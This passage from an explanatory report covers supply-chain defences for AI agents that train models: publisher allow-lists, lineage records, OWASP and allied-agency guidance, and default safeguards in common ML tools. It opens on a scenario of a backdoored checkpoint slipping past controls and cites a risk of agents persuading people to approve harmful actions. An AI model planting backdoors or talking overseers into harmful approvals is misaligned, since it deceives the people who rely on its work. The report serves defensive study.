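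The approved-publisher list is the only control likely to stop this model early, and only if the operator hasn't added the account because of its ranking. If the list blocks the model, the agent would start from the original company's checkpoint and perhaps score a few points lower on the benchmark. If the list fails and someone discovers the backdoor a year later, the hub can use the lineage record to find the agent's model and its descendants.

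### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten main risks for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Three entries apply directly to model training. ASI04 covers compromised components from outside suppliers, ASI08 covers false signals that spread through automated pipelines, and ASI09 covers people who approve harmful actions because an agent's explanation is convincing. The list organises risks and mitigations, and following it is voluntary.

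The guidance closest to this subject is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) advice on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025. The Centre revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the main additions recommend quarantining and testing AI data before full use. An ML agent following this advice would hold a new dataset in a separate place until it had passed some checks.

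TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the guidance also recommends having a plan for responding to supply-chain incidents. A lineage record would make such a plan much easier to carry out. But NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise, so a company could follow the document without adopting any particular control.

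On 1 May 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) calls it the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about AI agents. The guidance is for organisations that develop or use agents, particularly in critical infrastructure, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

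### What software enforces by default

The default safeguards in common tools mainly protect against harmful code. The `transformers` library blocks custom code, and PyTorch restricts pickle files. Hugging Face scans uploads, but a flagged repository can stay online and an agent may not see the warning.

Signing is less advanced in practice. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* notes that users still have to set up the signature check on download themselves. Red Hat distributes a component that checks a model's signature before a program starts, but only if an administrator has marked that program.

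Claude Code's auto mode reviews an agent's actions by default. This may stop a dangerous command, but it does not determine whether a dataset is clean. Neither Hugging Face nor the developers of the agents discussed here appear to require a waiting period, an approved publisher or a complete lineage record.

Better defaults would probably do more than advice. Fewer than one in ten of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied chose a waiting period on their own, while GitHub's new default applies to every Dependabot user who doesn't change it. Hugging Face could add a similar default to its download library, setting a minimum age for artifacts from unfamiliar accounts, so that agents would wait even if the people running them had never thought about it.
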